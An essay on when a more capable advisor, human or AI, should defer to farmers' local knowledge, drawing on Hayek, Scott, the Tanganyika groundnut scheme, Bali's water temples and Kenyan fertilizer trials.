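# How a more capable AI advisor should defer to local human knowledge

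## What does a farmer know that a more capable advisor does not?

An advisor, whether a human expert or an AI system, can understand a subject far better than the person it advises and still lack the facts that determine what that person should do. The question is when the advisor should defer to that person's judgement. Much of the theory comes from economists and political scientists who asked who should decide when nobody has all the relevant knowledge. Much of the evidence comes from farming, where governments and aid agencies have long sent experts to advise people who work their own land. Local knowledge is the usual term for what those people know from living and working in a place, including its particulars, their skills, and their own aims and limits.

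In *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, Pethe (2026) imagines a farmer in Kenya who has had a bad year. She speaks to an AI chat app in Kikuyu and sends it a photograph of her maize leaves. The app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a moth whose caterpillars have devastated African maize since 2016, and recommends a chemical spray that she cannot afford. Because the story is hypothetical, it isn't evidence of how often such apps go wrong, but it shows how an app can identify a pest correctly and still give advice the farmer can't use.

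General capability, meaning good reasoning and wide knowledge of a subject, is different from access to the facts of one case. More knowledge of insects would not have revealed what the farmer could spend. The two overlap a little, since a more capable advisor guesses better from what it has and knows better what to ask. *Malawi's new reality*, from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), reports that farmers in Malawi put pesticide or herbicide on only 2.3 percent of plots in the 2015/16 seasons. An advisor with figures like that might suspect that a smallholder will not buy a spray, but it would still have only an average, and this farmer could be an exception.

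### Four kinds of local knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of particulars in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argued against central economic planning. He granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but said it could not have knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine standing half idle, surplus stock, or a steamer about to sail with empty holds. Such facts change quickly. They also disappear from statistics, because a statistician produces totals by combining things that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on exactly those differences.

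A maize farmer can know what share of the plants is infested when an advisor does not. IFPRI cites an entomologist's rule that spraying makes sense once at least 10 to 20 percent of plants have the pest. An advisor can identify the species from a photograph of one chewed leaf, but the photograph doesn't show how much of the field is infested, so the advisor can't tell from it whether any spray is worth buying.

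Sensors can supply much of this knowledge. Okafor (2026), in *Kenyan agritech wins US$50,000 Innovate Africa grant*, describes solar-powered field cameras that detect pests and text the farmer, though the grant funds a six-month roll-out whose results are not yet available. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue more broadly that AI is eroding Hayek's case. For example, Walmart's headquarters can use sales data to learn what only a local shopkeeper once knew. But shops already record every sale at the till, while somebody has to pay for a camera before there is any such record of a small maize plot. Even then, the camera will not detect that a neighbour has half a bottle of insecticide left over.

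The farmer can mention the bottle. Hayek allowed for this when he wrote that people's special information gets used only if others leave the decision to them or decide with their "active coöperation". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote the sentence but omit the ending about cooperation, which is the part that fits an advisor.

Asking works less well for tacit skill, which a person can use but cannot fully put into words. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) gave the example of cyclists, who keep their balance without knowing how and may even hold a false theory of it. He argued that a skilled person attends to the whole performance while relying on details in the background. Turning full attention to the details spoils the performance, like a batsman who looks at the bat and misses the ball.

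In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott quotes the agronomist Albert Howard, who held that an experienced farmer can judge the health of soil from the vigour of the plants and a certain "glow" about them. She probably couldn't explain much about how she does it, but she can still tell an advisor that one corner of the field is in poor shape, and the advisor can use that judgement without knowing the grounds for it. Scott concedes that laboratory tests could confirm virtually all the expert judgements he describes, but he adds that testing is slower and more expensive.

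Watching people work can also reveal knowledge they cannot put into words. Scott retells a second-hand story about a doctor who could spot early syphilis without knowing how. Two colleagues observed his examinations for weeks before all three realised that he was reacting to a slight tremor of the patients' eyes. Polanyi doubted that such analysis ever captures a whole skill, because a learner who knows all the parts must still discover the knack of combining them.

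More data may capture more of this knowledge than either of them expected. Polanyi gave the classification of insects as an example of knowledge that nobody can get from books, and said it took years of professional practice. The app in Pethe's story identifies a pest from a photograph. Image models don't need a written rule to do this because they learn from labelled examples, much as Polanyi's students learned from specimens. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that software can extract a lot of tacit know-how from records of experts at work. They make exceptions for judgements that depend on bodily perception and for rare cases with little data, but they expect both exceptions to shrink. The feel of wet soil in one valley falls under both, so software may take longer to learn it than most other tacit knowledge.

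Scott uses *metis*, a Greek word for the cunning of Odysseus, to mean practical skill in situations that are similar but never quite the same. It is the basis of his larger argument about why state schemes fail. Metis overlaps with tacit skill, but Scott emphasizes know-how that fits one setting, and people can often explain a fair part of it. He compares the captain of a large ship with a harbour pilot. The captain's skill is more general, but he hands over control because the pilot knows the port's sandbars and currents. Much of the pilot's knowledge would be useless in another port.

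In the Malaysian village where Scott did fieldwork, red ants were ruining the fruit of a prized mango tree. An elderly neighbour, Mat Isa, knew that small black ants were their enemies, and that black-ant queens would lay eggs in the curled dry leaves of the nipah palm. He spent several weeks collecting leaves full of eggs and set them against the trunk. The black ants drove the red ones off. Mongabay's *Fighting Africa's fall armyworm invasion with radio shows and phone apps* (2019) reports that farmers also use ants against fall armyworm, dabbing fish soup on their maize to attract ants that eat the caterpillars. Anne-Sophie Poisot, an adviser at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, recalled that one farmer specified which fish to use and how much to dilute the soup.

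Neither story is a controlled trial. Scott watched a single tree, with no untreated tree for comparison, and Mongabay reports what farmers saw in their own fields. Scott concedes that people who do not ask why a technique works are more likely to draw false conclusions from it. He is also sure that Mat Isa would have used a cheap pesticide if the local shop had sold one.

An advisor could learn such things by asking, but it would first have to know that there was something to ask about. A camera would have recorded only an old man laying leaves under a tree. Mat Isa explained what he was doing when Scott asked, though a little reluctantly, since he thought the matter humdrum. Scott believed that few agricultural officials would have thought to ask. Once somebody has written the method down, an advisor can pass it on to thousands of farmers, but only a local test can show whether fish soup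 draws the right ants in another district.

Scott would say that this still understates metis. He thinks it is more than a set of local values to plug into a general formula, and likens the formula to grammar and metis to actual speech. That seems right for the harbour pilot, but less convincing for another of his examples, the Native American advice to plant maize when oak leaves are the size of a squirrel's ear. The rule works because it tracks the local spring each year, whereas an almanac gives a fixed date. Scott allows that soil temperature might serve just as well. If so, an advisor with a soil thermometer would lose little by not knowing the rule.

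The app in Pethe's story didn't know the farmer's budget. People also know their own aims and how much risk they can bear. Hayek included such things when he wrote of "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". The right response to armyworm depends on what the farmer can afford. Devex's *The search is on for nontoxic solutions to fall armyworm across Africa* notes that effective sprays that do less harm to people typically cost more, and that some farmers who cannot afford pesticide pick the caterpillars off by hand.

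Risk can matter even when a farmer has the cash. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spray costs $30 and saves $50 worth of maize in four seasons out of five, but none in the fifth. On average, she gains $10 a season by using it. A farmer with savings should probably buy it, but one who would go hungry for weeks before the harvest if she lost $30 may reasonably refuse, even if she accepts all the advisor's figures.

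No field sensor measures any of this. Purchase records might help, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig observe that predictions of what people want get worse as their preferences become more unusual. The obvious way to find out is to ask, and a single question about price would have fixed the app's advice. Asking well takes some skill. *Grounding AI in practice* (Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju) reports on discussions with about 30 agricultural field officers from seven countries, who used small talk and follow-up questions partly to bring out values and difficulties that farmers had not put into words. Sometimes farmers have not yet worked out what they want, and *Agricultural Extension* (Anderson and Feder, 2004) lists helping them clarify their goals among the purposes of an advisory service. Unlike the other kinds of knowledge, a farmer's aims are part of what makes a result good or bad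 for her, so an advisor that predicted her harvest perfectly would still need to know them.

### Deferring on a fact and deferring on the decision

"The advisor should defer to the farmer" can mean that it should defer on facts, adopting her beliefs in place of its own, or that it should defer on the decision, leaving the choice to her whether or not it agrees.

Suppose a farmer reports caterpillars on one plant in twenty and wants to spray today, and the advisor controls a stock of subsidised insecticide. The advisor might accept her count but refuse to release the insecticide because 5 percent is below the level at which spraying pays. It has then deferred to her on the fact but overridden her decision, meaning it has acted against the judgement of the person on the spot. Or it might suspect that she has miscounted, tell her so, explain that spraying looks like a waste of money on her figures,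 and release the insecticide anyway because the field is hers. It has then deferred to her on the decision while keeping its own view of the fact.

Whether the advisor should accept the farmer's count depends on how accurate she is compared with the advisor's other evidence. Her accuracy also matters when deciding whether to leave the choice to her, but so do other things, such as who bears the loss if the choice is bad.

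### Agricultural extension as a test case

Agricultural extension services bring research and advice to farmers, usually through field officers. The United States created its national system with the Smith-Lever Act of 1914, and it now links more than 100 universities to agents near most of the country's roughly 3,000 counties. According to Pethe, over 100 countries have some such service. Extension makes a good test case because it has often sent people with better science to advise people who know their own fields better. Evaluators also went back to measure the results, and few other fields have such a long record of what happened when experts instructed people or listened to them. Madhur Gautam, for example, assessed the World Bank's support for extension in Kenya between 1982 and 1998, partly through a household survey.

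The comparison with AI has limits, however, because an AI system can hold a separate conversation with every farmer and an extension officer cannot. Davis and colleagues give the recommended ratio as about one officer to 500 farmers and say that in many countries it is closer to one to 5,000, which is also Pethe's figure for Kenya. An officer with 5,000 farmers who made four visits on each of 250 working days a year would reach each farmer once in five years, which helps explain why officers fell back on generic advice. Some of extension's failures therefore came from a shortage of officers' time, and an AI advisor need not repeat them. Hayek's point about statistics also applies less to an advisor that can listen to each farmer instead of relying on averages. But an officer who did visit could walk the field and notice when a farmer hesitated, which is harder to do by phone.

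Extension officers were also often no more capable than the farmers they advised, even on the science. Niu and Ragasa (2018), in *Selective attention and information loss in the lab-to-farm knowledge chain*, studied how knowledge of pit planting, a fairly well-known technique, passed through Malawi's extension system. They asked the same questions of researchers, extension officers, the "lead farmers" whom officers train, and other farmers. Most of the loss occurred between researchers and officers and between officers and lead farmers, before the advice reached ordinary farmers. A farmer who ignored her extension officer may have been ignoring a garbled version of the research. If she did well as a result, that is only weak evidence for ignoring an advisor that has the research right.

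## What happened when planners overrode farmers?

Farmers can ignore an extension officer whose advice is garbled. They have less choice when a government clears the land itself, as Britain did in Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania) in the late 1940s, or turns expert advice into law, as the authorities in Bali did in the 1970s. Scientists backed the planners in both places, but both projects failed badly, for different reasons.

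### The Tanganyika groundnut scheme

In 1946 Britain was short of edible fats. Frank Samuel, managing director of the United Africa Company, flew over Tanganyika and wondered whether the empty bush could grow groundnuts (peanuts). *Environment, Memory, and the Groundnut Scheme* (Esselborn 2013) describes what followed. The government sent a mission under John Wakefield, an agronomist with 18 years' experience in Tanganyika. After nine weeks in East Africa, the mission proposed clearing 3.21 million acres, an area about the size of Connecticut, and dividing it into 107 mechanised fields of 30,000 acres each. From 1950 these would yield at least 600,000 tons of groundnuts a year. The capital cost would be £24 million, which the planners expected to recover in two to three years. The Cabinet approved the scheme in January 1947, and ships were landing men and machinery the next month.

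The first site was Kongwa, in the dry centre of Tanganyika. Local people knew it as the "country of perpetual drought". The territory's governor advised against it, and a missionary who tried to farm in the region in 1878 had given up for lack of water. According to Esselborn, the best rainfall records of the time also put Kongwa well below the minimum for groundnuts. A history of the scheme from San José State University is less critical of the planners, describing the rainfall as borderline and the data as almost non-existent. But if there were so few records, the planners had more reason to ask people who had lived through the dry years.

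The planners did look at one piece of local evidence. Their mission found people at Kongwa growing groundnuts successfully on small plots, and it dug up one-fortieth of an acre of their crop as a sample. The sample showed that groundnuts could grow there in that season, but the growers could probably have told the mission how often the crop failed.

In most places there were few people to ask, because the planners preferred land that was "uninhabited, tsetse-infected and waterless". They wanted to avoid the delay and political trouble of negotiating with existing users. They also decided against a pilot project. The Labour MP Ian Mikardo defended that decision in 1950, saying that nobody could learn much about farming 100,000 acres "by digging up a single cabbage patch".

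At Kongwa the soil was full of clay and quartz. It baked so hard in the dry season that a standard ploughshare wore out within five hours, and anything still in the ground after the rains was almost impossible to dig out. At times, three-quarters of the tractors on the sites were out of action. The scheme's staff soon had to work only in the wet season, as African farmers did, a practice colonists had long put down to laziness.

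In the second year, when the plan called for 600,000 acres of groundnuts, workers cleared fewer than 50,000. Drought then ruined much of what they had planted. The Otago Daily Times' *Ground-nut Scheme* (1949) estimated that year's harvest at about 2,000 tons, against the 56,000 originally expected. In total, the scheme imported more groundnuts as seed than it produced. The operators withdrew in early 1951, and Britain wrote off nearly £36 million, or about £900 million in 2011 prices. They had cleared less than 7 percent of the planned area, and almost nine-tenths of that was so poor that nobody was growing crops on it by 1955.

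The planners failed partly because they did not listen to farmers, but they also ignored other experts. Agronomists at the Colonial Office warned in 1946 that it would be next to impossible to find such large blocks of uniform land in East Africa. The scheme's own mission to North America reported that American growers often preferred mules to tractors and kept their groundnut fields fairly small. An advisor could have found this evidence without meeting any Tanganyikans. Even Wakefield's 18 years in the territory were not enough, because the planners needed to know how one district's soil and rain behaved.

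A pilot at Kongwa would have revealed the problems with the soil and the machines within a year, for a tiny fraction of the money. It might have missed the drought, because rainfall was adequate in the first growing season and failed only in the second. Economists who reviewed the scheme in 1981 thought Britain should not have needed to farm the land, because West African smallholders would have supplied the groundnuts at much lower cost in return for better incentives and moderate spending on infrastructure.

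The bad news arrived early enough to save most of the money, so slow feedback was not the main trouble. By the end of 1947, workers had done 5 percent of the year's scheduled clearing and spending had doubled, yet the official review found "no more reason now than there was a year ago" to doubt the project. According to Esselborn, Minister of Food John Strachey and the scheme's managers then put more effort into concealing the extent of the problems until after the February 1950 election than into fixing them.

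### Bali's water temples

Balinese farmers grow rice on terraces irrigated from rivers. They belong to *subaks*, associations of roughly a hundred farmers who draw water from a common source, and several subaks may share a larger temple. *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004) gives the example of ten subaks below one weir whose representatives meet at their temple once a year to decide when everyone will plant.

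In the early 1970s Indonesia was struggling to feed a growing population, and the Green Revolution offered a way to do it by spreading high-yielding crop varieties, fertilisers and pesticides. The government in Bali, on the advice of consultants from the Asian Development Bank, legally required farmers to grow two or three crops a year of the new, fast-maturing rice. By 1977 the new varieties covered 70 percent of the terraces in south-central Bali. Farmers now had to replant as often as they could, and they stopped following the schedules of the temples, which official reports had mentioned only as a "rice cult".

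The schedules had solved a problem that the consultants overlooked. A dry field needs the most water at the start of a crop, so the river may run short if everyone plants at once. But if neighbours plant at different times, rats, insects and plant diseases can move from each harvested field to one that is still growing. The pests run out of food only when a large area lies fallow at the same time. Lansing and Miller cite field data showing pest losses of about 1 percent where farmers synchronised their harvests, and more than 50 percent under continual cropping.

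They reduce the problem to a game between two farmers, one upstream of the other, who can each plant on one of two dates. A full harvest counts as 1. If both choose the same date, the upstream farmer takes the water first and gets 1, while the downstream farmer loses a share δ to water shortage and gets 1 − δ. If they choose different dates, both have enough water, but pests cross between the fields and each farmer loses a share ρ, leaving 1 − ρ. The upstream farmer always does better by planting at the same time as the neighbour. The downstream farmer agrees only if pests would do at least as much damage as the water shortage (ρ ≥ δ).

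Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full harvest is 1. If the two farmers plant together, water shortage reduces the downstream farmer's harvest to 0.7, while the upstream farmer gets the full 1. If they plant apart, pests reduce both harvests to 0.5. Both farmers therefore want to plant together and only need somebody to name the date, which a temple can do without any power to punish.

Now suppose that pests reduce each harvest by only 0.2 when the farmers plant on different dates. If the upstream farmer has already planted, an advisor who considers only the downstream farmer should recommend the other date, because 0.8 is better than 0.7. But this advice lowers the upstream farmer's harvest by 0.2 and raises the downstream farmer's by only 0.1. Both farmers would do better to plant together and split the water shortage equally, which would give each 0.85, but an advisor who looked at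 one field at a time would not find this arrangement.

The consultants' advice had a similar flaw. An agronomist who tests a fast-maturing variety on an isolated plot sees the extra crop each year but not the effect on pests, which always have food somewhere when a whole valley replants straight after each harvest.

District offices in Bali soon reported "chaos in the water scheduling" and "explosions of pest populations". Scientists responded by changing the rice variety. Ludwig and Poliseli (2018), in *Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge*, retell the sequence from the work of anthropologist Stephen Lansing. The first variety, IR-8, succumbed to an insect called the brown planthopper. Its replacement, IR-36, resisted the planthopper but succumbed to tungro virus, and the next, PB-50, to a fungal disease. Each change dealt with the latest pest but left the schedule unchanged.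 Output fell sharply between 1982 and 1985, and in the worst-hit areas pests destroyed nearly the whole crop. Balinese farmers remember the period as a time of hunger.

Lansing went to Bali to study the history of its temples, but the farmers wanted to talk about their rice. *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, a 1994 *Boston Globe* feature, reports that Lansing tried to explain the temples' role to the Asian Development Bank, which paid little attention until there was a computer simulation. The National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets* likewise reports that officials persisted with their plan despite the warnings.

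Lansing built the simulation with James Kremer, an ecologist. It covered 172 subaks along two rivers and calculated rainfall, river flow, rice growth and the spread of pests. They used it to compare seven ways of scheduling the crops. Water shortage was worst when all 172 subaks followed one schedule, and pest damage was worst when each subak followed its own. The temples' actual arrangement, with 14 groups of subaks each following its own schedule, gave the best balance between the two. It did best with both the traditional rice and the new varieties, so the scientists' seed could have worked with the farmers' calendar. Lansing later joined a project to adapt the program so that farmers could fit new varieties into the old system.

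Ludwig and Poliseli argue that the farmers understood the mechanism well. A 1998 survey reported by Lansing and Miller supports this: farmers in upstream subaks worried more about pests and those downstream worried more about water, as the game predicts. But by then the farmers had lived through the crisis, and some may have learned the mechanism from it. In another use of the simulation, each subak copied whichever of its four nearest neighbours had the best harvest, and within ten simulated years the valley settled into patterns that matched the real ones. So a good schedule could have emerged without anyone working out why it was good, and an advisor that interviewed a few farmers might not have heard the reason. The advisor would have had to notice that the farmers planted together and ask what would happen if they stopped.

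In *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper*, Hauser-Schäublin (2012) accuses Lansing of choosing sources to fit the theory, and notes that the anthropologist Andrew Vayda discussed other possible causes of the pest explosion. Pesticides are an obvious candidate, since they also kill the insects that eat pests. Lansing's simulation doesn't settle the question either. Its predicted yields correlated with actual yields at about 0.90, but over only two harvests. A re-analysis, *Coordination in irrigation systems* (2006), found that the subaks' ability to organise themselves in the model depended on its assumptions about pests and how farmers make decisions. Harvests began to recover after farmers went back to planting together, which fits Lansing's explanation but doesn't rule out the others. The loss of coordinated planting probably contributed a lot to the pest explosion, but this evidence doesn't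 show how much.

### Scott's four conditions

James C. Scott has a general theory of such failures. Its central term is "high modernism", which *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) explains as the attempt to reorder society by science and theory. Scott argues in *Seeing Like a State* that disasters require four things together: a state that simplifies people and land into categories it can administer, planners with great high-modernist faith in scientific design, a government willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist.

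The theory best fits Tanzania's villagisation campaign of the 1970s. President Julius Nyerere's government moved at least five million rural people into planned villages, where it hoped to provide schools, clinics and tractors. Officials put many villages on poor soil or too far from the fields for farmers to guard their crops. They sometimes burned the old houses to stop people from going back. The country had to import large amounts of food. Scott calls the groundnut scheme a "dress rehearsal" for the campaign.

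But the scheme lacked much of the coercion. The colonial government did put down a workers' strike by force in 1947, and the scheme would probably have displaced many people if it had lasted longer. Still, many Tanganyikans treated it as an opportunity, taking jobs when it suited them or selling eggs and chickens to the staff at high prices. One historian argues that its demand for labour worsened famines around Kongwa, while another thinks its wages helped people in the south through bad harvests. The British government made the decisions, and newspapers and the opposition in Britain attacked the scheme relentlessly.

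It still failed, so a plan can go badly wrong with very little force behind it. British taxpayers bore most of the loss, and the government gave up after four years, whereas in Tanzania the farmers themselves bore the loss, and many could not refuse. Scott's last two conditions seem to explain how a mistake becomes a disaster for local people better than they explain the mistake itself. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* makes the related point that the book teaches more than that authoritarianism is bad, and that it is at its best as a critique of rule by experts.

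In Bali all four conditions held, at least at first. Because planners compelled farmers to change, a whole district switched calendars at once, leaving few neighbours on the old calendar for comparison. Compulsion also stopped farmers from returning to the old calendar as soon as the pests arrived. But the damage came from everyone replanting continuously, and pests would have spread just as well if farmers had done so because they trusted the advice. The society was also less weak than it looked, since pressure from the farmers eventually helped bring back coordinated planting.

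### The case against Scott

The economist Paul Seabright, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, accuses Scott of exploiting an ambiguity in the word "fail". The claim that grand plans fail is a truism if it means only that they achieve less than their supporters hoped. If it means that the world would have been better off without them, it is false of scientific agriculture, which Scott lists alongside Soviet collectivisation. Most of the more than eight billion people alive today eat food grown with synthetic fertiliser, improved varieties and machinery. The Green Revolution, which went wrong in Bali, also helped to prevent severe famine in India.

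Seabright thinks people simply prefer stories in which experts fail, and offers one in which they succeed. In the early 1970s a couple with no experience of wine-making bought land in the Languedoc, in southern France. Two professors, one an expert on wine and the other on the geology of vineyards, told them that the site was theoretically ideal and that careful science could produce a great wine there. The couple followed their advice. Critics compared the couple's first declared vintage, from 1978, to Château Lafite.

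In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, his review of Scott's book, the economist J. Bradford DeLong (1999) adds that people are often glad to lose their traditional skills. He quotes Scott's own examples: few people missed darning once machine-made stockings were cheap, or scrubbing clothes on a river stone. Likewise, a farming family that has to judge the coming season from the sky, and goes hungry if it is wrong, may be very skilled and still want irrigation, or a salaried job for its children.

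DeLong also doubts that local arrangements always protect local people. In a later essay for Cato Unbound, he describes great landlords in the late Roman Empire who hired soldiers away from the frontier to use as thugs. The emperor could not see what was happening in the countryside, but that did not make the tenants any freer. Scholars disagree over a similar issue in Bali, where Lansing describes associations run by farmers, while Hauser-Schäublin maintains that rival lords competed for control of a major temple. An AI advisor that defers to "the community" may therefore be deferring to whoever controls the water.

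The best reply to Seabright uses Scott's own four conditions. India was a democracy during the Green Revolution, and its government promoted the new seed mainly through subsidies and guaranteed prices. A farmer could sow a strip of it and go back to the old variety if it did badly. On this reading, Scott's theory doesn't predict disaster in India, because the coercion was missing. The Languedoc couple also chose their advisors, and the professors had studied that particular piece of land, whereas nobody had properly studied the land at Kongwa. So the successes of scientific farming refute the slogan that local knowledge is good and planning is bad, but not Scott's claim about the four conditions. Testing that claim properly would require comparing places where governments ordered farmers to plant the new seed with places where they only sold it.

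This reply defends Scott's theory better than it defends his book. Seabright is right that Scott repeatedly moves from the careful claim to a general lament, and his occasional acknowledgement of what science has achieved does not correct this.

The farmers who want to leave their know-how behind have good reason to welcome better tools, such as a proper irrigation system, and an advisor should take that wish seriously. But that doesn't mean planners can do without what those farmers know in the meantime, including which end of a field floods.

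### Why failures give no failure rate

Historians know Kongwa and Bali so well because things went wrong there, whereas projects that meet their targets rarely become famous. DeLong asks why Scott opened his book with German foresters, whose single-species plantations eventually sickened, rather than with the English agricultural revolution, which used systematic experiments to work out sustainable crop rotations. The groundnut scheme is an especially poor guide to planning in general because it had many faults, any one of which might have sunk it. The economists who studied it in 1981 warned against generalising from it.

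The record is less dramatic when every project is counted. Morales and Mongcopa report in *Best Practices in Irrigation and Drainage* that 56 percent of the 120 irrigation and drainage projects the Asian Development Bank had rated by the end of 2005 were successful, which is mediocre but far from uniform failure. The figure does not separate projects that consulted farmers from those that did not, so it can't show how often overriding farmers leads to failure. The two case histories are good evidence of how such projects can fail, but an advisor can't use them to estimate how likely it is to be wrong when it disagrees with a farmer.

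### An advisor with millions of clients and no power to compel

An AI farm advisor cannot clear anyone's land or make triple-cropping compulsory. If it recommended groundnuts to a farmer at Kongwa, the farmer could answer that the rains fail too often, and plant something else. This ability to refuse protects against bad advice, and the groundnut scheme had no such protection. Farmers would lose it if a bank or crop insurer required them to follow the advice to get a loan or policy.

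The freedom to refuse also does little for a farmer whose neighbours accept the advice. If an app told every farmer in a Balinese valley that a fast-maturing variety leaves time for a third crop, one might refuse, remembering why the valley used to lie fallow, but pests would still arrive from the fields next door. Deferring to each farmer separately would not help much, because no single farmer can create a common fallow. The advisor has to recognise that some decisions belong to a group, and check what the neighbours are planting before it suggests a planting date.

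An AI advisor's reach also makes its mistakes harder to detect. If one officer gives bad advice, farmers in the next district do better and people may notice. When millions of farmers get the same bad advice in the same season, there may be no unaffected district to compare them with. The developers could avoid this by introducing a major change in a few places first, but they would need to choose the places carefully. A trial that gave the advice to every second field in Bali would have been useless, because the two sets of fields share their pests. It would have needed to compare whole valleys, over enough seasons to include a dry one.

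Unlike the consultants of the 1970s, an AI advisor could ask thousands of farmers each week what is eating their rice. But the groundnut scheme's managers also had early reports, so asking helps only if someone is prepared to withdraw the advice when the answers are bad. An advisor that talks to all the farmers in a valley might also propose a common planting date. Judging by Lansing and Miller's game, farmers would follow it willingly wherever pests do more harm than sharing the water. If a temple or an irrigation association already sets the date, the advisor should find out how it chose that date before proposing another.

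## When are farmers right to reject expert advice, and when are they wrong?

The failures at Kongwa and in Bali can't show who is usually right when an advisor and a farmer disagree. Field experiments give better evidence, because researchers can try the expert's method and the farmer's side by side on the same land and weigh both harvests. In western Kenya economists tested the government's advice on fertilizer this way, and in Indonesia they tested the habits of experienced seaweed farmers. In both places the farmers were right about one thing and wrong about another.

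### Fertilizer in Busia

The Kenyan Ministry of Agriculture advised maize farmers to buy hybrid seed, apply one fertilizer at planting, and add another as a "top dressing" when the maize was knee-high. On experimental farms, hybrid seed and fertilizer had raised yields by 40 to 100 percent. Most farmers in Busia, a poor district near the Ugandan border, ignored the advice. Only 37 percent had ever used fertilizer, and 24 percent had used it in the previous year.

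Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2008), in *How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?*, tested whether the farmers had good reason. Over six growing seasons from July 2000, International Child Support, a Dutch NGO, picked farmers at random from lists of parents at local schools and measured out three small adjacent plots on each farm. In the first trials, the plots were assigned at random: one got top dressing alone, one got the ministry's full package, and the farmer planted the third as usual, with traditional seed and no fertilizer. Later trials dropped the full package and compared different amounts of top dressing. The NGO paid for the inputs, helped apply them and weighed the harvest, but otherwise asked farmers to farm as they normally would.

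The table gives the average increase in yield over the comparison plot and the return, which is the profit or loss on the extra inputs as a percentage of their cost. Standard errors are in brackets, and the true average probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

| What the plot received | Increase in yield, % | Average return over the season, % | Median return, % | Plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
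| ¼ teaspoon of top dressing per planting hole | 28.1 (6.8) | 4.8 (38.8) | −27.7 | 112 |
| ½ teaspoon | 47.6 (6.1) | 36.0 (16.9) | 23.9 | 202 |
| 1 teaspoon | 63.1 (8.2) | −10.8 (8.4) | −16.9 | 274 |
| The ministry's full package | 90.6 (15.4) | −38.9 (10.4) | −49.4 | 85 |

The full package nearly doubled yields on ordinary farms, as the ministry's evidence had suggested. But a farmer who spent 1,000 shillings on it got back extra maize worth only about 610, so the farmers who refused it were right.

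The experts had found the method that grew the most maize, but farmers needed one that grew enough extra maize to pay for the inputs. *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer* (Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, 2011) shows the difference. The first half-teaspoon of fertilizer per plant cost about $20 an acre and added about $25 worth of maize. Among farmers who tried both amounts in the same season, the second half-teaspoon also cost about $20 an acre but added less than $12 worth. An adviser who compared only the harvests would recommend the full teaspoon, and a farmer who followed that advice would lose more than $8 an acre compared with stopping at half. Some extension officers were already recommending half a teaspoon.

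The official dose could make sense if fertilizer were cheaper. If the government paid two-thirds of the cost, the second half-teaspoon would return about 42 percent over a season. So an advisor can't determine the right dose from agronomy alone, and would have to keep checking local fertilizer and maize prices.

Farmers who used no fertilizer were also forgoing income. The 2008 paper estimates that half a teaspoon would have earned the average farmer about 1,100 shillings a season, more than a month's agricultural wages. That assumes she stores the extra maize until just before the next harvest, when prices peak. The 2011 paper uses the lower prices right after harvest and puts the return at 15 to 27 percent a season, depending on how much extra labour fertilizer takes. By its figures, a farmer who skipped fertilizer was passing up a good rate of return on a small sum, since the gain was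 only about $5 an acre before labour, on a crop worth about $96.

Some of these estimates are much firmer than others. The loss on the full package is far too large to be chance. The loss on a full teaspoon could be chance on its own, but the comparison on the same farms supports it. The quarter-teaspoon return is too imprecise to rely on. It is also oddly low, because a quarter-teaspoon gave more than half the yield gain of a half-teaspoon for half the fertilizer, so its return should have been at least as high. Noise or a difference between seasons probably explains this.

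Risk doesn't seem to justify using no fertilizer. In roughly the worst one in seven outcomes, farmers were better off without it, but profits varied only slightly more with fertilizer. Farmers apply top dressing after the maize has come up, so they can keep their money if the rains fail early. They can also start with a single kilogram, which cost about 30 shillings.

### Did the farmers really reject fertilizer?

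In interviews before the trials, fewer than 2 percent of the farmers called fertilizer unprofitable, while 79 percent said they didn't have enough money for it. Of those who took part in the trials, 97.7 percent planned to use fertilizer the following season, but only 36.4 percent did.

Duflo and colleagues attribute this mainly to procrastination. Farmers have cash right after a harvest but put off the trip to the shop, and by top-dressing time, when the next crop is knee-high, they have spent the money. When the NGO offered free delivery of full-price fertilizer right after the harvest, use rose by 47 to 70 percent. The same offer at top-dressing time had no effect, according to the 2008 paper.

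Almost none of the farmers believed that fertilizer doesn't pay, so an advisor would have been wrong to infer that judgement from their behaviour and defer to it. Lecturing them on yields wouldn't have helped either, because they already believed what the lecture would have told them. The helpful advice was to buy half the official amount of fertilizer in the week they sold their maize.

### Do returns differ from farm to farm?

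The economist Tavneet Suri has a different explanation for why so many Kenyan farmers pass up profitable inputs. Suri's *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (2009, final version 2011) used surveys of maize-growing households across Kenya between 1996 and 2004. About 90 percent had planted hybrid maize at some time, so they knew what it was. Yet at least 30 percent of households switched into or out of it from one survey period to the next.

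Because some households switched, Suri could compare their yields with and without hybrid seed. Suri's model separates how good a household is at growing maize in general from how much it gains by growing hybrid. The average gain, before the cost of obtaining the seed, was about 60 percent, but gains varied widely. Households that kept switching gained almost nothing from hybrid, while steady users gained a good deal. The largest potential gains, about 150 percent, were among a fifth of the farmers, who never planted hybrid.

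These farmers lived far from anyone who sold seed or fertilizer. Hybrid seed had the same price throughout Kenya, so a seller couldn't charge extra in a remote village and had little reason to open a shop there. Suri argues that staying with traditional seed was sensible given the cost of the journey. But the 150 percent is extrapolated from other households' experience, because nobody observed these farmers growing hybrid maize during the study. The pattern also holds mainly when two districts with very high adult mortality are left out. I would trust the estimate less than a weighed harvest, though it covers far more of the country.

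The Busia trials found little of this variation. Farmers' characteristics explained only 8 percent of the differences in measured returns, and a farm's return in one trial didn't predict its return in the next. But this is weak evidence that farms are alike. Duflo and colleagues warn that the measured return for any single farm is very noisy, because the plots were tiny. Only 61 farmers took part twice, and the margin of error is so wide that their returns could have repeated perfectly. The trials also covered only one district, where conditions presumably differ less than across a whole country.

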